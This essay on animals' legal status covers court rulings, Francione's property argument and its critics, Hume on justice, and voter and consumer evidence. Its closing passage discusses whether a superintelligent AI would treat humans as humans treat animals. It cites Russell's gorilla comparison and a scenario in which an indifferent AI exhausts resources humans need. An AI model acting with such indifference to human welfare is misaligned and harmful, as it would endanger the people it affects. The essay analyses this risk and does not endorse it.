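Ecuador's judges could rely on a constitutional text that no American court has. In other countries the legal text was less helpful, and procedure mattered more. In Argentina an association can sue over the environment without showing an injury of its own, which a US federal court would require. In India and Pakistan the higher courts have long heard cases that campaigners bring in the public interest. Judges in these countries therefore seldom had to decide whether an animal can sue.

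Judges abroad also had more freedom over remedies. Argentina's environmental law requires judges to protect the general interest effectively, which allowed Mauricio to send a chimpanzee abroad. Minallah spent months overseeing the removal of a zoo's animals. New York's judges, by contrast, cited Happy's proposed move to a sanctuary as a reason to refuse the writ.

Who held the animal may explain the outcomes as much as the law does. Sandra, Cecilia and Kaavan all lived in public zoos, and the government had agreed to Cecilia's move. Chucho's zoo belonged to a private foundation, which fought the case and won. No final ruling in these cases took an animal from a lawful private owner.

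### Did the rights reach farmed animals?

Mauricio's judgment cites a 1983 Argentine case about capturing dolphins, in which the government argued that people also catch fish and use cows, pigs and sheep. The judge in that case replied that dolphins were a cultural resource as well as a natural one. That argument protects animals that the public admires, but not pigs. In *Nagaraja*, the Indian judges accepted the cruelty statute's exceptions for food and experiments as necessary.

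In 2019 PETA filed a constitutional complaint in Germany in the name of male piglets, which farmers could still castrate without anaesthetic. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint in 2021. By then a ban on the practice, which parliament had passed years earlier and then postponed, had come into force.

Later laws that grant rights have mostly followed Ecuador in protecting wild animals. Panama gave sea turtles a right to live and move freely in a healthy environment in 2023. In 2025 the Peruvian municipality of Satipo recognised rights for the Amazon's stingless bees, which some people also keep for honey. Voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt rejected a proposal to give primates rights to life and integrity by about three to one in February 2022, less than three weeks after the Estrellita judgment.

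Colombia's legislators have done more for bulls than its judges did for the bear Chucho. A 2024 law bans bullfighting from 2027 without giving bulls legal rights, and the Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2025.

### The predicted upheaval

In July 2018 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand issued the broadest ruling, which declared the entire animal kingdom, including birds and fish, to be legal entities with the rights of a living person and made the state's residents their guardians. The High Court of Punjab and Haryana repeated the declaration in 2019. The Uttarakhand case began with horse-drawn carts, and the court's practical orders covered matters such as loads, veterinary checks and work in hot weather. People in these states still buy and sell buffalo and slaughter chickens.

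So recognising an animal's rights doesn't by itself disrupt farming, research or pet ownership, even when a court recognises the rights of every animal at once. The New York majority assumed that later judges would have to apply the principle to its full extent. Judges elsewhere have applied it much more narrowly, and Ecuador's court limited it in the same judgment that recognised the rights.

These cases only partly test the prediction, because no court has yet given a pig or a hen a right to liberty and enforced it. The closest test is *Nagaraja*, which stopped people from using their own animals in a popular sport. The ruling did lead to serious unrest, which Tamil Nadu's government ended by making the sport legal again.

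## Is property status the reason that animals are weakly protected?

Gary Francione, a legal scholar at Rutgers University, thinks that animals will keep losing most conflicts with people, in parliaments as well as in courts, for as long as people own them. His critics reply that ownership can come with strict limits, and that animals fare badly mainly because too few voters and politicians give them priority. If Francione is right, better welfare laws can achieve very little, whereas his critics' view implies that campaigners can achieve a great deal without changing animals' status as property.

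### Francione's argument

Francione (1996), in *Animals as Property*, argues roughly as follows.

1. In law, animals are things and not persons, and most of those that people use are somebody's property.
2. Protective statutes forbid "unnecessary" suffering. To apply them, someone has to weigh what people gain from hurting an animal against what the animal loses.
3. The owner comes to that weighing with legal rights, including the right to use property. The animal has interests but no rights, and as property it exists only for its owner's purposes.
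4. The law takes the use of the animal as given and considers only whether a particular treatment serves that use. It mostly trusts owners to judge this, because a sensible owner has no reason to damage valuable property.
5. The owner therefore wins unless the suffering serves no accepted purpose, as when someone tortures an animal for fun.
6. More careful weighing wouldn't help, because the difference in legal status has already decided the result. Animals will get serious protection only when they stop being property.

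Francione calls this system "legal welfarism". According to *Animals, Property and the Law* (1996), Animal People's review of the book that sets out his theory, he argues that laws on "humane" treatment prevent only economically inefficient uses of animals.

Francione's favourite example is the federal slaughter law. In *Some brief comments on animal rights* (2020), he points out that Congress justified compulsory stunning partly on the grounds that it made work safer and improved products. A conscious steer thrashing on a chain injures workers and damages its own carcass, so stunning it saves money. He thinks the law leaves out chickens because they are too small and cheap for the same protection to save money.

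Francione's remedy is a single right, the right not to be property. He calls it absurd to give animals every right that humans have. Under his proposal, people would look after the domestic animals now alive but stop breeding more. He compares ending animals' property status to abolishing slavery. Some slave owners were kinder than others, but the world condemns all slavery because every form of it lets owners override slaves' basic interests for their own benefit. Francione (2004), in *Animals--Property or Persons?*, adds that nobody can give equal consideration to the interests of a being that is property, whether a slave or a cow.

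He doesn't expect judges to make the change. In 1996 he called it unrealistic to expect a court to end property status even for chimpanzees, and no American court has done so since. Steven Wise agreed in *Thunder Without Rain* that only an end to property status can protect animals' interests, but he spent the following decades trying to persuade courts.

### Does the owner always win?

The fourth and fifth steps accurately describe much of animal law, especially in American states that exempt customary farming from their cruelty statutes. But owners sometimes lose, as the farmer did in *Ford v. Wiley*, a case Francione cites in support of his view.

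The slaughter law is also weaker evidence than it looks. If stunning were always profitable, most slaughterhouses would do it without a statute. Some welfare laws cost owners money, which is why pork producers fought California's Proposition 12.

The law has even limited owners' freedom to kill their animals. German hatcheries used to kill tens of millions of male chicks a year, because males of egg-laying breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly for meat. In 2019 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that the hatcheries' economic interest was not by itself a good enough reason to kill the chicks, although it let the practice continue until alternatives were ready. Parliament banned the killing from 2022. Farmers still send hens to slaughter when they lay too few eggs.

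Francione's 1996 essay offers a possible answer to such cases by distinguishing laws that regulate a use of animals from laws that prohibit one. A law requiring bigger laboratory cages leaves all of an animal's interests open to trade-offs, whereas a ban on a type of experiment gives the animal an interest that no benefit to people can outweigh. Francione regards this as the beginning of the end of property status, and by that standard the German ban could count as a small step in that direction.

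This answer makes the theory hard to refute, because weak laws can be taken as evidence that property status prevents protection, and strong laws as evidence that property status is giving way. In a review of Francione's 1996 book *Rain Without Thunder*, Wicklund accepts Francione's evidence that activists' methods have made little progress towards rights. But he rejects the claim that nobody who works within the property system can win rights for animals in the long term.

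### Defences of ownership

The federal judge Richard Posner and the law professor Richard Epstein go further and argue that ownership can be good for animals. *Animal Property Rights* (2021) places both in the welfare tradition, which keeps animals as property and relies on cruelty laws. In *Rattling the Cage*, a review of a book by Wise, Posner described the early cruelty laws much as Francione does, as bans on little more than sadism. But he also argued that making animals property is one way to protect them, because people tend to protect what they own. Epstein similarly pointed out that animals in the wild face hunger, disease and predators with no one to feed or shelter them.

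Posner and Epstein also had reasons to oppose rights for animals. According to Famous Trials' *The Case AGAINST Recognizing Animals as "Persons" for Legal Purposes*, Posner worried that such rights might harm animals as well as people, and Epstein held that humans will always have different moral obligations to their own species.

The argument from incentives works when the owner's interests coincide with the animal's. South Africa has let people own wild animals since 1991, and private owners now keep more than half of the country's white rhinos, many of them guarded by expensive anti-poaching patrols. A dairy farmer has good reason to treat an infected udder. But owners have a financial reason to protect only what makes an animal valuable to them, which may be a small part of what matters to the animal. The same dairy farmer has no financial reason to keep a cow alive once her yield falls,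 and a pig farmer may earn more by confining sows tightly.

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane defends ownership on different grounds. *Ownership and justice for animals* (Cochrane, 2009) starts from the jurist A. M. Honoré's list of eleven standard elements of ownership, such as the rights to possess, use, take income from and transfer a thing. Someone can own a thing while lacking several of these. The owner of a barrel of beer, for example, can't simply sell glasses of it to passers-by. So a cow's status as property doesn't settle what her owner may do to her.

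Cochrane also rejects the idea that property can't hold rights, since shareholders own companies and companies hold rights. The example shows that something can be owned and still hold rights, but a company's rights usually serve its owners, whereas a cow's rights would restrict her owner. His better example is the British ban on producing foie gras, which protects geese from force-feeding even though the practice would benefit producers, chefs and diners.

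Cochrane then considers whether possessing, using or transferring an animal is harmful in itself. Owning an adult human would be a grave wrong because it stops that person from choosing and revising a life plan. Cochrane thinks most animals can't make such plans, so keeping a cat is more like looking after a small child. He makes exceptions for wild animals, which suffer in captivity, and possibly for great apes and whales. Using an animal in ways that hurt or kill it does harm it, so he would end meat farming and painful experiments.

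One obvious objection is that some humans can't form life plans either. Cochrane replies that child labour is still wrong because it usually causes suffering. That reply doesn't explain why it would be wrong to own a profoundly disabled adult and use that person painlessly, which most people would find abhorrent. Francione's single right rules out such ownership directly.

### Comparisons that test the claim

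The political scientist Robert Garner, in *Political Ideology and the Legal Status of Animals*, accepts that animals can't have full rights while people own them. But he argues that ending ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fairly high level of protection.

He points first to wild animals. Nobody owns a free-living fox, yet it has no right to life or liberty. Britain's general cruelty statute of 1911 protected only domestic and captive animals, so a pet rabbit had better protection from cruelty than a wild one until Parliament passed another statute in 1996. Fish are an even clearer case, because the UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006 covers farmed salmon but exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. Property has even helped some wild animals. An anti-hunting charity bought about 2,000 acres in the west of England to keep hunts out.

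Being unowned is therefore not enough to protect an animal. But the comparison doesn't refute Francione, because a wild fish is still a legal thing that anyone with a licence can turn into property by catching it. He wants people to stop treating animals as resources altogether, and no law has required that for fish.

Dogs and pigs are both property, but a farmer may lawfully do things to a pig that could be a felony if done to a dog, so property status can't explain the difference. The difference also casts doubt on Francione's analogy in The Philosopher's *Animals Property and Personhood*, that an owner may value a dog much as one values a mobile phone. An owner may smash a phone but must feed a dog and may not torture it, however little the owner values it, because other people's concern for dogs has shaped the law. Yet the owner of a healthy dog can usually have it put down, so property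 status may still limit how much protection even a popular animal gets.

Protection also differs between countries that treat animals as property in the same way. Garner compares Britain, which banned veal crates in 1990 and sow stalls in 1999, with the United States, which has no federal law on how farmers keep animals. He attributes the difference to the stronger American farm lobby, a less interested public, and a form of liberalism that leaves the treatment of animals to individual choice. New Zealand, Austria, Switzerland and the UK all treat animals as property, and Fraser noted in a 2016 dissertation, *Legal personhood for animals in New Zealand*, that they shared first place in an international ranking of animal protection.

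Francione answers in The Philosopher that the differences between countries are small compared with the suffering they all allow. He has a point, since even the highest-ranked countries let farmers kill healthy animals for food. Every country also treats animals as property, so comparing countries can't measure how much difference ownership makes. And Garner concedes that respect for property rights makes American cruelty laws harder to enforce and improve.

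The abolition of slavery in the United States is the nearest thing to a direct test. It ended the property status of about four million people, so nobody could legally sell them or their children any more. This made an enormous difference, but southern states soon used vagrancy laws and convict leasing to force many freed people back into unpaid work. If animals stopped being property, they would probably be easier to exploit than freed people were, since they can't testify, organise or vote.

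Property status is probably one cause of animals' weak protection, though not the main one. It lets an owner do anything to an animal that the law doesn't forbid, including kill it, so campaigners have to win every restriction separately. This matters less for dogs than for chickens because dogs have many more defenders.

Francione and Garner also disagree less than they seem to about what has to change first. Francione thinks the law will stay much as it is until many more people believe that enjoying the taste of meat can't justify killing animals. Garner agrees that attitudes come first, and adds that by the time people are ready to abolish property status, other laws will have made it redundant.

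The philosopher Sharisse Kanet argues in *Legal Patiency* that classing animals as property also makes people take the laws that protect them less seriously. That is plausible, but the clauses declaring that animals are "not things" have hardly changed farming. Those clauses changed the label but left ownership in place, so their small effect doesn't show what a change in status would do.

### What the alternatives would mean for a dairy cow

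A dairy cow gives milk only after she has had a calf. Farmers therefore usually inseminate her about once a year and take each calf away soon after birth. They typically send her to slaughter at around five or six, although cows can live to 20.

Cochrane would let a farmer own and milk a cow but not hurt or kill her. This is possible but would be very expensive. Her calves, roughly half of them male, would also need homes, and all of them could live for many years without giving the farmer much income. Ahimsa, a small British dairy, has operated without slaughter and charged several times the supermarket price for its milk. Francione argues that animal products made with little or no suffering would cost too much for most people, and that anyone who cared enough about animals to pay that much probably wouldn't buy them.

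David Favre, a law professor at Michigan State University, proposes a middle category he calls equitable self-ownership. It borrows from the law of trusts, which can split ownership of an estate between a child who benefits from it and an adult who manages it. A farmer would keep the legal title to a cow, and the cow would hold the equitable title to herself. The farmer would have to act in her interests, like a guardian, and would struggle to justify slaughtering her for money. As Kanet describes the scheme, an owner could choose to transfer the equitable title. Few dairy farmers would do so unless the law required it.

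Favre has also proposed a new kind of lawsuit for animals. Cupp (2007), in *A Dubious Grail*, treats it as an attempt to move gradually towards abolishing or modifying their property status.

Kanet objects that Favre's proposal would make animals both property and persons, even though property by definition has no rights. That objection depends on the orthodox theory of personhood. Under Visa Kurki's bundle theory, a cow could hold some rights and still be property.

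Kanet proposes a third category, the "legal patient", for sentient animals, which would be neither persons nor property. A legal patient would have the right to bodily integrity and to sue for injuries through a human representative. In Kanet's example, a dog whose owner made him fight wins damages that pay for his treatment and a new home.

The effect of this on the dairy cow is much less clear. Insemination, dehorning and slaughter all interfere with her body, but Kanet allows exceptions to the right and doesn't say whether food production would be one. Kanet suggests class actions for animals on factory farms when their care "deviates from accepted standards". If farmers set those standards, the cow's lawyer would face the same problem as a prosecutor in a state that exempts customary farming.

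The word "right" tells us little until we know what can override it. The legal scholar Saskia Stucki usefully distinguishes two strengths of right in *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* (2020). Simple rights are the weak rights that one can already derive from welfare statutes, such as a cow's right to be stunned before a slaughterhouse cuts her throat. Almost any recognised human interest can outweigh them, so calling them rights would change little for farm animals. Fundamental rights would resemble human rights and protect basic interests, such as life, bodily integrity and freedom. Anyone who infringed them would need a much stronger justification than, for example, a wish for cheaper milk.

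Full personhood would give a cow such rights, let her sue through a guardian, and end ownership of her. Nobody could sell her or kill her for food, and dairy farming would almost certainly end. Francione's single right would have much the same effect, but he puts less weight on lawsuits. He thinks the interesting question is "why the cow is there in the first place", rather than whether she can sue a farmer for cruelty.

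### Who would compensate the owners?

Ending the ownership of animals would take something valuable from millions of people. Ben Davy, a professor of land policy, argues in *Animal Personhood, Property, And Compensation* (IACL-AIDC Blog) that writers on animal rights have largely ignored this loss. Many constitutions require the state to pay when it takes private property. Davy cites the US case *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court required compensation for a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of a property. He concludes that only a constitutional amendment could free the government from paying.

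This claim is probably too strong. *Lucas* was about beachfront land, and in the same opinion the court warned that owners of movable property should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless. In 1979 the court had let Congress ban the sale of objects made with eagle feathers without compensating their owners. But in 2015 it held that the government must pay when it takes a farmer's raisins. Declaring cows to be persons would go further than a sales ban because it would remove their owners' title, so it is uncertain whether the government would have to pay.

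The sums would be large but conceivable. In 2025 the United States had about 9.5 million dairy cows, worth around $3,000 each, so buying all of them would have cost a little under $30 billion. That excludes beef cattle, pigs and poultry, as well as the barns and milking parlours that would lose most of their value.

Davy finds a reply in the history of slavery. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. After the American Civil War, however, the Fourteenth Amendment voided all claims for the loss of slaves. An amendment freeing animals could likewise void their owners' claims. Davy also argues that the animals have a claim of their own, because people have wronged them. Society would have to pay for the surviving animals' lifelong care and would also owe reparations for past generations.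 The claim to care is much clearer than the claim to reparations, because animals that have died cannot be compensated.

A slow phase-out would reduce the cost of compensation. In 2013 the Netherlands banned mink farming but gave existing farmers until 2024 to stop. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2016 even without full compensation, partly because farmers had so long to recover their investments. When Covid-19 spread through the farms, the government brought the deadline forward to 2021 and compensated the farmers. A ban on breeding would be harder for dairy farmers than the Dutch ban was for mink farmers, because without new calves their cows would soon stop giving milk. Dairy farmers would need many years' notice before it began.

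## Why do people who accept animal sentience keep animals as property?

Most people accept that animals can suffer, and most of them also eat meat and see nothing wrong with owning a dog. In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an explanation that applies even to people who understand what animals feel. He thought that people keep rules of justice only with those who can make trouble for them, which animals can't. Surveys and referendums suggest that this is a large part of the answer. But most people also seem to believe sincerely that humans may use animals if they do so humanely.

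### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

Hume used "justice" mainly to mean rules about who owns what. He argued that such rules exist only because they are useful, and he tested this by imagining situations where they would be useless. Nobody divides up the air, because there is enough for everyone. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owns it. Property rules are useful when goods are moderately scarce and people are only partly selfish.

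Hume then imagined a rational species living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. The "laws of humanity" would bind people to give these creatures "gentle usage". But the creatures could have no rights or property, because humans could take whatever they wanted and never suffer for it. Only humans could keep a rule against taking things from the creatures, and they would gain nothing from it. Hume would not call this relationship a society, since it consists of "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

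Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist humans, and argued that we would owe them kindness but they would have no rights. He wrote that this is "plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals", and left it to others to decide how far animals can reason. The answer hardly matters to his argument, because he had already supposed that the weak creatures were rational. On his account, evidence that chimpanzees plan ahead might lead people to treat them more kindly, but it would not give them rights.

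Philosophers now use the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which rules of justice arise. They usually list moderate scarcity, limited generosity and, because of this passage, rough equality of power.

### Does justice depend on power?

If Hume's passage is read as a claim about what people owe each other, it implies that weakness removes a group's claim to justice, so an army that acquired better guns would gain the right to take its neighbours' land. Hume seems to have been uneasy about this himself. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them as towards animals, and that Europeans then threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also called men's power over women a "severe tyranny", though he thought women could usually break it by charm.

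The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that Hume's condition would exclude people with serious disabilities as well as animals. She thinks we owe justice to any being that can flourish, even if it has nothing to bargain with. This reply is natural for anyone who thinks babies have rights and don't merely benefit from adults' kindness.

Hume's defenders mostly answer that he was describing how rules of justice begin and spread. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), points out that children don't make the rules, yet adults can agree on rules that give children rights. On Baier's charitable reading, Hume meant only that the weak can't depend on the strong to include them. Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, rejects the reading, held by Nussbaum and the political theorist Brian Barry, that Hume treated justice as a deal for mutual advantage. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias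 de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, argues that the passage is about the frontiers of justice, which can widen. Limongi adds that through sympathy humans feel the emotions of creatures they live with, so no such creature is wholly unable to make its resentment felt.

Hume's text partly supports Limongi. Hume described justice spreading from the family to the society and then to relations between societies. But he said it spreads because societies deal with each other "for mutual convenience and advantage", and a cow can't take part in such dealings. For Hume, sympathy leads to humane treatment, not to justice. Limongi accepts that animals are the one case where Hume seems to endorse exclusion from justice.

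Hume's condition is therefore hard to accept as a moral theory, but it is much better as an explanation of why the rules people agree on leave animals out.

### How the explanation works

Two neighboring farmers could each steal the other's sheep, and each could retaliate. Both do better if they respect each other's property. Each therefore has a selfish reason to keep that rule as long as the other does, but neither has a similar reason to make a rule with the sheep.

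Animals can help people, as when a horse pulls a plough, or hurt them, as when a bull kills a farmer. But a horse can't refuse to plough until it has a contract, and a farmer can build a stronger fence to contain the bull. People can get what they want from animals without offering them rights in return, and animals can't punish people for withholding those rights.

Any protection for animals must therefore come from human sympathy and from people who campaign or go to court for them. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, explains why this protection is weak. People feel for distant creatures but mostly act for those close to them. Even then, helping is largely optional, since Hume admired people who do a lot of good but seldom blamed those who do little. Kindness also gives way when it conflicts with the stronger party's interests, and it leaves the weaker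 party just as weak. Finally, the stronger party decides what is good for the weaker one.

This is a fair description of much animal law. It also helps explain why dogs, which many people are fond of, get more protection than pigs.

Hume explains why nothing forces people to give animals rights, but not why people don't give them voluntarily. People give rights to orphaned babies without being forced, partly because everyone has been a baby and anyone may leave an orphan behind. Those reasons don't apply to animals, but explaining why people's sympathy for animals stops short of granting them rights still requires evidence about what people want.

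### What people say they want

In the United States, Gallup (2015) found that 62% of adults thought animals deserve some protection but that people may still use them, which is roughly the position the law already takes. Another 32% wanted animals to have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, up from 25% in 2008. Only 3% thought animals need little protection.

Support for equal rights is also much weaker than it sounds. The Week's *One-third of Americans think animals should have the same rights as people* compares the 32% who supported equal rights with a 2012 poll in which 5% of Americans called themselves vegetarian. Even if every vegetarian supported equal rights, more than four in five supporters ate meat.

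In a 2023 European Union survey of 26,376 people, 84% said their country should protect farmed animals better, according to the farming site 3tres3 (2023). The trade publication Meat-Milk reports that 60% would pay more for products from animal-friendly farms, including 26% who would pay at most 5% more. Only about a third would accept a larger increase.

The survey in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* asked 1,061 US adults to rate from 0 to 100 how well the law protects various groups, including animals and companies, and how well it should. It also asked whether each group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether its members should be able to sue in at least some cases.

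| | Animals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Protection the law gives now, as respondents saw it | 40.75 | 79.70 |
| Protection the law should give | 73.00 | 48.05 |
| Includes at least some persons | 48.12% | 53.99% |
| Should be able to sue in some cases | 47.68% | 66.67% |

Respondents wanted the law to protect animals considerably more than companies, but believed it protected companies more. One would expect this if legal protection depended more on power than on public sympathy. A company can hire lawyers, lobby legislators and threaten to move its factory. But the respondents weren't legal experts, and the figures show only how protected they thought each group was.

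Nearly half of the survey respondents accepted that some animals are persons. People can say this in a survey without giving anything up, so how they vote and what they buy are better evidence of what they will accept.

### Voting for cage-free eggs and buying the others

Proposition 12, California's law on space for breeding pigs, also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. It passed in 2018 with 62.7% of the vote, according to UC Law SF (2018), but only about 15% of the eggs sold in the state that year were cage-free. The gap was even wider in 2008, when 63% of voters supported a ban on small cages for hens. As the economist Jayson Lusk pointed out in *Why don't people vote like they shop*, 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from such cages.

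People can accept that animals are sentient and still keep them as property without being hypocrites. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, explain how with a simple model. Suppose each shopper buys a dozen eggs, and one of them, Ana, is bothered by every dozen caged eggs that anyone buys, and avoiding each dozen is worth λ to her. Cage-free eggs cost *d* more, and *N* other shoppers buy caged ones.

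- As a shopper, Ana can prevent the sale of only one dozen caged eggs. She buys cage-free if λ is greater than *d*.
- As a voter, she can help to prevent all the sales. She supports a ban if λ × (*N* + 1) is greater than *d*.

In California the average price difference was $1.37 a dozen. If λ is one cent, Ana won't pay $1.37 to prevent one cent's worth of harm. But if she and 999 others buy caged eggs, a ban prevents $10 worth of harm and still costs her only $1.37, so she can sensibly buy caged eggs and also vote to ban them.

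Vukina and colleagues compared votes with egg sales in 18,837 Californian precincts. On average, the share voting for the ban was 47 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of egg sales. The gap tended to be wider where cage-free eggs cost relatively more. The model predicts this, but the result isn't strong evidence for it, because almost any theory would predict that higher prices deter shoppers.

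In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with real food and money. They had people choose a snack and then vote on whether to ban snacks made with eggs from caged hens. In the control group, about 80% of those who had chosen such a snack voted for the ban. The results gave some support to the idea that people don't realise what they are buying, and little to the idea behind Vukina's model.

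Both causes probably matter. Ana's reasoning would have little force in a laboratory, where a ban removes only a few snacks, yet the gap was still large, so ignorance must explain some of it. But ignorance probably doesn't explain all of it, because cartons in Californian shops were often labelled "cage-free" and the price difference was hard to miss.

Sales figures understate how much people care about hens. A ban works somewhat like the farmers' agreement about sheep, since each shopper accepts a higher price provided everyone else pays it too. The hens benefit from a rule they had no part in making, as Baier said children can.

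### The Swiss votes of 2022

Swiss voters rejected three proposals in 2022 to protect animals further. One was a February proposal in Basel-Stadt to grant rights to primates, which lost by 38,150 votes to 12,895 (Canton of Basel-Stadt, *Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022*, 2022). *The Swiss Primate Case* (Blattner and Fasel, 2021) describes the three-year legal dispute that preceded the vote. On the same day, 20.9% of voters nationally supported a ban on experiments on animals and humans (Federal Statistical Office, 2022).

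In September 2022, Switzerland voted on factory farming. The proposal would have made the 2018 rules of Bio Suisse, an organic farming association, the minimum standard for all livestock, including imports, after a transition of up to 25 years. It won 37.1% of the vote. Stahl (2023) reports in *Massentierhaltungsinitiative scheitert* that Basel-Stadt was the only canton with a majority in favour, at 55%.

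Within about seven months, a majority in Basel-Stadt supported stricter farming rules and three-quarters rejected rights for primates. Cost can't explain the difference, because the farming proposal would have made food more expensive, while the primate rights would have directly bound only public bodies and cost the average voter practically nothing. Many people in Basel apparently wanted humans to treat animals better but didn't want animals to have rights of their own.

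gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022), a survey taken after the vote, asked people why they had voted as they did. When opponents of the farming proposal gave their main reason, 45% said in one way or another that the existing rules were enough, and 17% mentioned costs or prices. Yet 48% of opponents agreed that factory-like farms, with up to 27,000 chickens or 1,500 pigs in a building, were unworthy of Swiss agriculture.

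Many of these voters disliked factory farming but believed the law already dealt with it. The farmers' union, SBV (2022), had told them Switzerland's animal protection law was the strictest in the world. A welfare statute can therefore make further reform harder by reassuring people who would otherwise be worried.

### Other explanations

**Farmers' political influence.** The factory farming proposal was ahead in early polls. The farmers' union then led the campaign against it, and opponents dominated newspaper advertising, according to Stahl. In Peter's *Abolishing factory farming in Switzerland*, a leader of the campaign for the proposal admits that the other side had far more resources and concludes that farming reform doesn't work without farmers' support. The voting pattern is consistent with this, as gfs.bern found that 63% of people with little trust in farmers voted for the proposal,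 compared with only 15% of those with very high trust.

Reform may have been easier to pass in California because nearly all the state's pork came from farmers in other states, who couldn't vote there. Farmers' influence explains why particular reforms fail, but not why voters in Basel so heavily rejected rights for primates, when no farmer's income was at stake.

People can accept that a chicken feels pain and still think it feels very little. But such beliefs may be partly a result of eating meat. In 2010 the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave people either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Bastian and other colleagues later found that people who expected to eat meat soon rated the minds of food animals lower. These effects come from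 short experiments and may not last. They suggest that better evidence about cows' minds would change fewer diets than one might hope, because some people would have a motive to discount it.

Habit is one reason. Most people grow up eating meat and seldom need to justify it. When the psychologist Jared Piazza and colleagues asked people to do so, the great majority of answers were that meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. People also keep pets as property out of habit. A cat's legal status rarely affects its daily life, so even devoted owners have little reason to think about it.

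The simplest explanation is **the belief that humans matter more**, which accounts for the gap between support for welfare and support for rights better than the other explanations do. Psychologist Matti Wilks and colleagues asked 622 people, a mix of adults and children aged five to nine, whom they would save in an emergency. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would save ten pigs over one person. People seem to learn the adult view, or at least strengthen it, as they grow up.

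Even so, preferring to save a human in an emergency doesn't justify killing a pig for a sandwich. Someone could rank humans far above pigs and still think a pig's life matters more than a person's lunch. The belief in human priority is probably sincere, but people apply it even to trivial human interests, and they can do so partly because the pig can't object, so Hume's explanation and this one support each other.

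The share of Americans who find medical testing on animals morally acceptable fell from 65% in 2001 to 47% in 2025, according to Gallup figures cited by the campaign group Rise for Animals.

### Does treatment improve as people get richer?

Many rich countries have passed stricter animal protection laws, as one might expect if protection depends on sympathy, since richer people can more easily afford humane farming. But richer people also buy more meat, and since the 1960s a growing share of it has been chicken.

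| Place | Reforms | Animal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No battery cages for hens since 1992 | 6.2 million chickens on farms in 1985 and about 12.6 million in 2021; slightly fewer cattle and pigs |
| United States | 19 state measures on farm animal welfare, in 11 states, by 2022 | Fewer than 2 billion chickens slaughtered in 1960, and more than 9 billion a year now |
| World | Barren battery cages illegal in the European Union since 2012, with similar bans in some other countries | About 8 billion land animals slaughtered in 1961, and more than 80 billion a year now |

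Switzerland has some of the world's strictest animal welfare rules, and a Swiss hen almost certainly lives better than her predecessor did in a battery cage. But the number of chickens there has doubled, according to Schweizer Bauer's *Wie wird die Massentierhaltungs-Initiative abschneiden* (2022).

The number of animals slaughtered worldwide each year has grown about tenfold since 1961, while the human population has not quite tripled. Much of the increase comes from the switch to chicken. One beef animal yields as much meat as well over 100 chickens, so a family that replaces beef with chicken causes many more animals to live and die on farms. Chickens are also among the most tightly confined farm animals. Total suffering on the world's farms has very probably risen, even if reforms have helped the average hen in Europe.

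Wealth doesn't have the same effect everywhere. In China, meat consumption rose from under 5 kg per person a year in the early 1960s to more than 60 kg, and the country still has no general national law against cruelty to animals. Indians have also become much richer but eat less than 10 kg each, largely for religious and cultural reasons. In Switzerland, gfs.bern found no significant link between household income and how people voted on factory farming. Education made more difference, as 48% of university graduates supported the proposal, compared with 30% of people who left education after compulsory schooling.

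Meat consumption can also fall in a rich country. Germans ate around 60 kg each in 2018 and about 52 kg in 2023. But most of the drop was in pork, and they ate about as much poultry as before, so the number of animals they ate fell much less than the weight.

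## Does human treatment of animals predict how a more intelligent AI would treat humans?

Most people accept that animals can suffer but continue to use them. Some AI researchers fear that an AI more intelligent than humans would put humans in the animals' position. The comparison gives good reason to think that humans' lives would then depend on what the AI wanted, but it is a poor guide to what the AI would want.

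### The argument and its three predictions

Few people who make the comparison spell it out, but it needs steps like these.

1. Humans control other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Humans use that control mainly for their own purposes, although most of them accept that animals can suffer.
3. AI will become more intelligent than humans and gain similar control over them.
4. Whoever controls less intelligent beings treats them roughly as humans treat animals.
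5. So AI will treat humans roughly as humans treat animals.

The first two steps are broadly right. The third is a forecast, and some experts reject it. The fourth is the weakest because it generalises from a single species.

The conclusion that a more intelligent AI would treat humans as humans treat animals is also vague, since people treat gorillas, chickens and cats very differently. Depending on the animal, it could mean that the AI would harm humans through indifference, use them as a resource, or care for them well but deny them freedom.

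The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared humans to gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans allow. People who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against the gorillas in it, so the comparison suggests that a more intelligent AI could harm humans through indifference. Russell himself used it only to ask whether humans could keep control of their future alongside more intelligent machines.

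Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) reports a scenario from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI more intelligent than humans. In his scenario, an AI indifferent to humans uses up critical resources and leaves the world uninhabitable for them.

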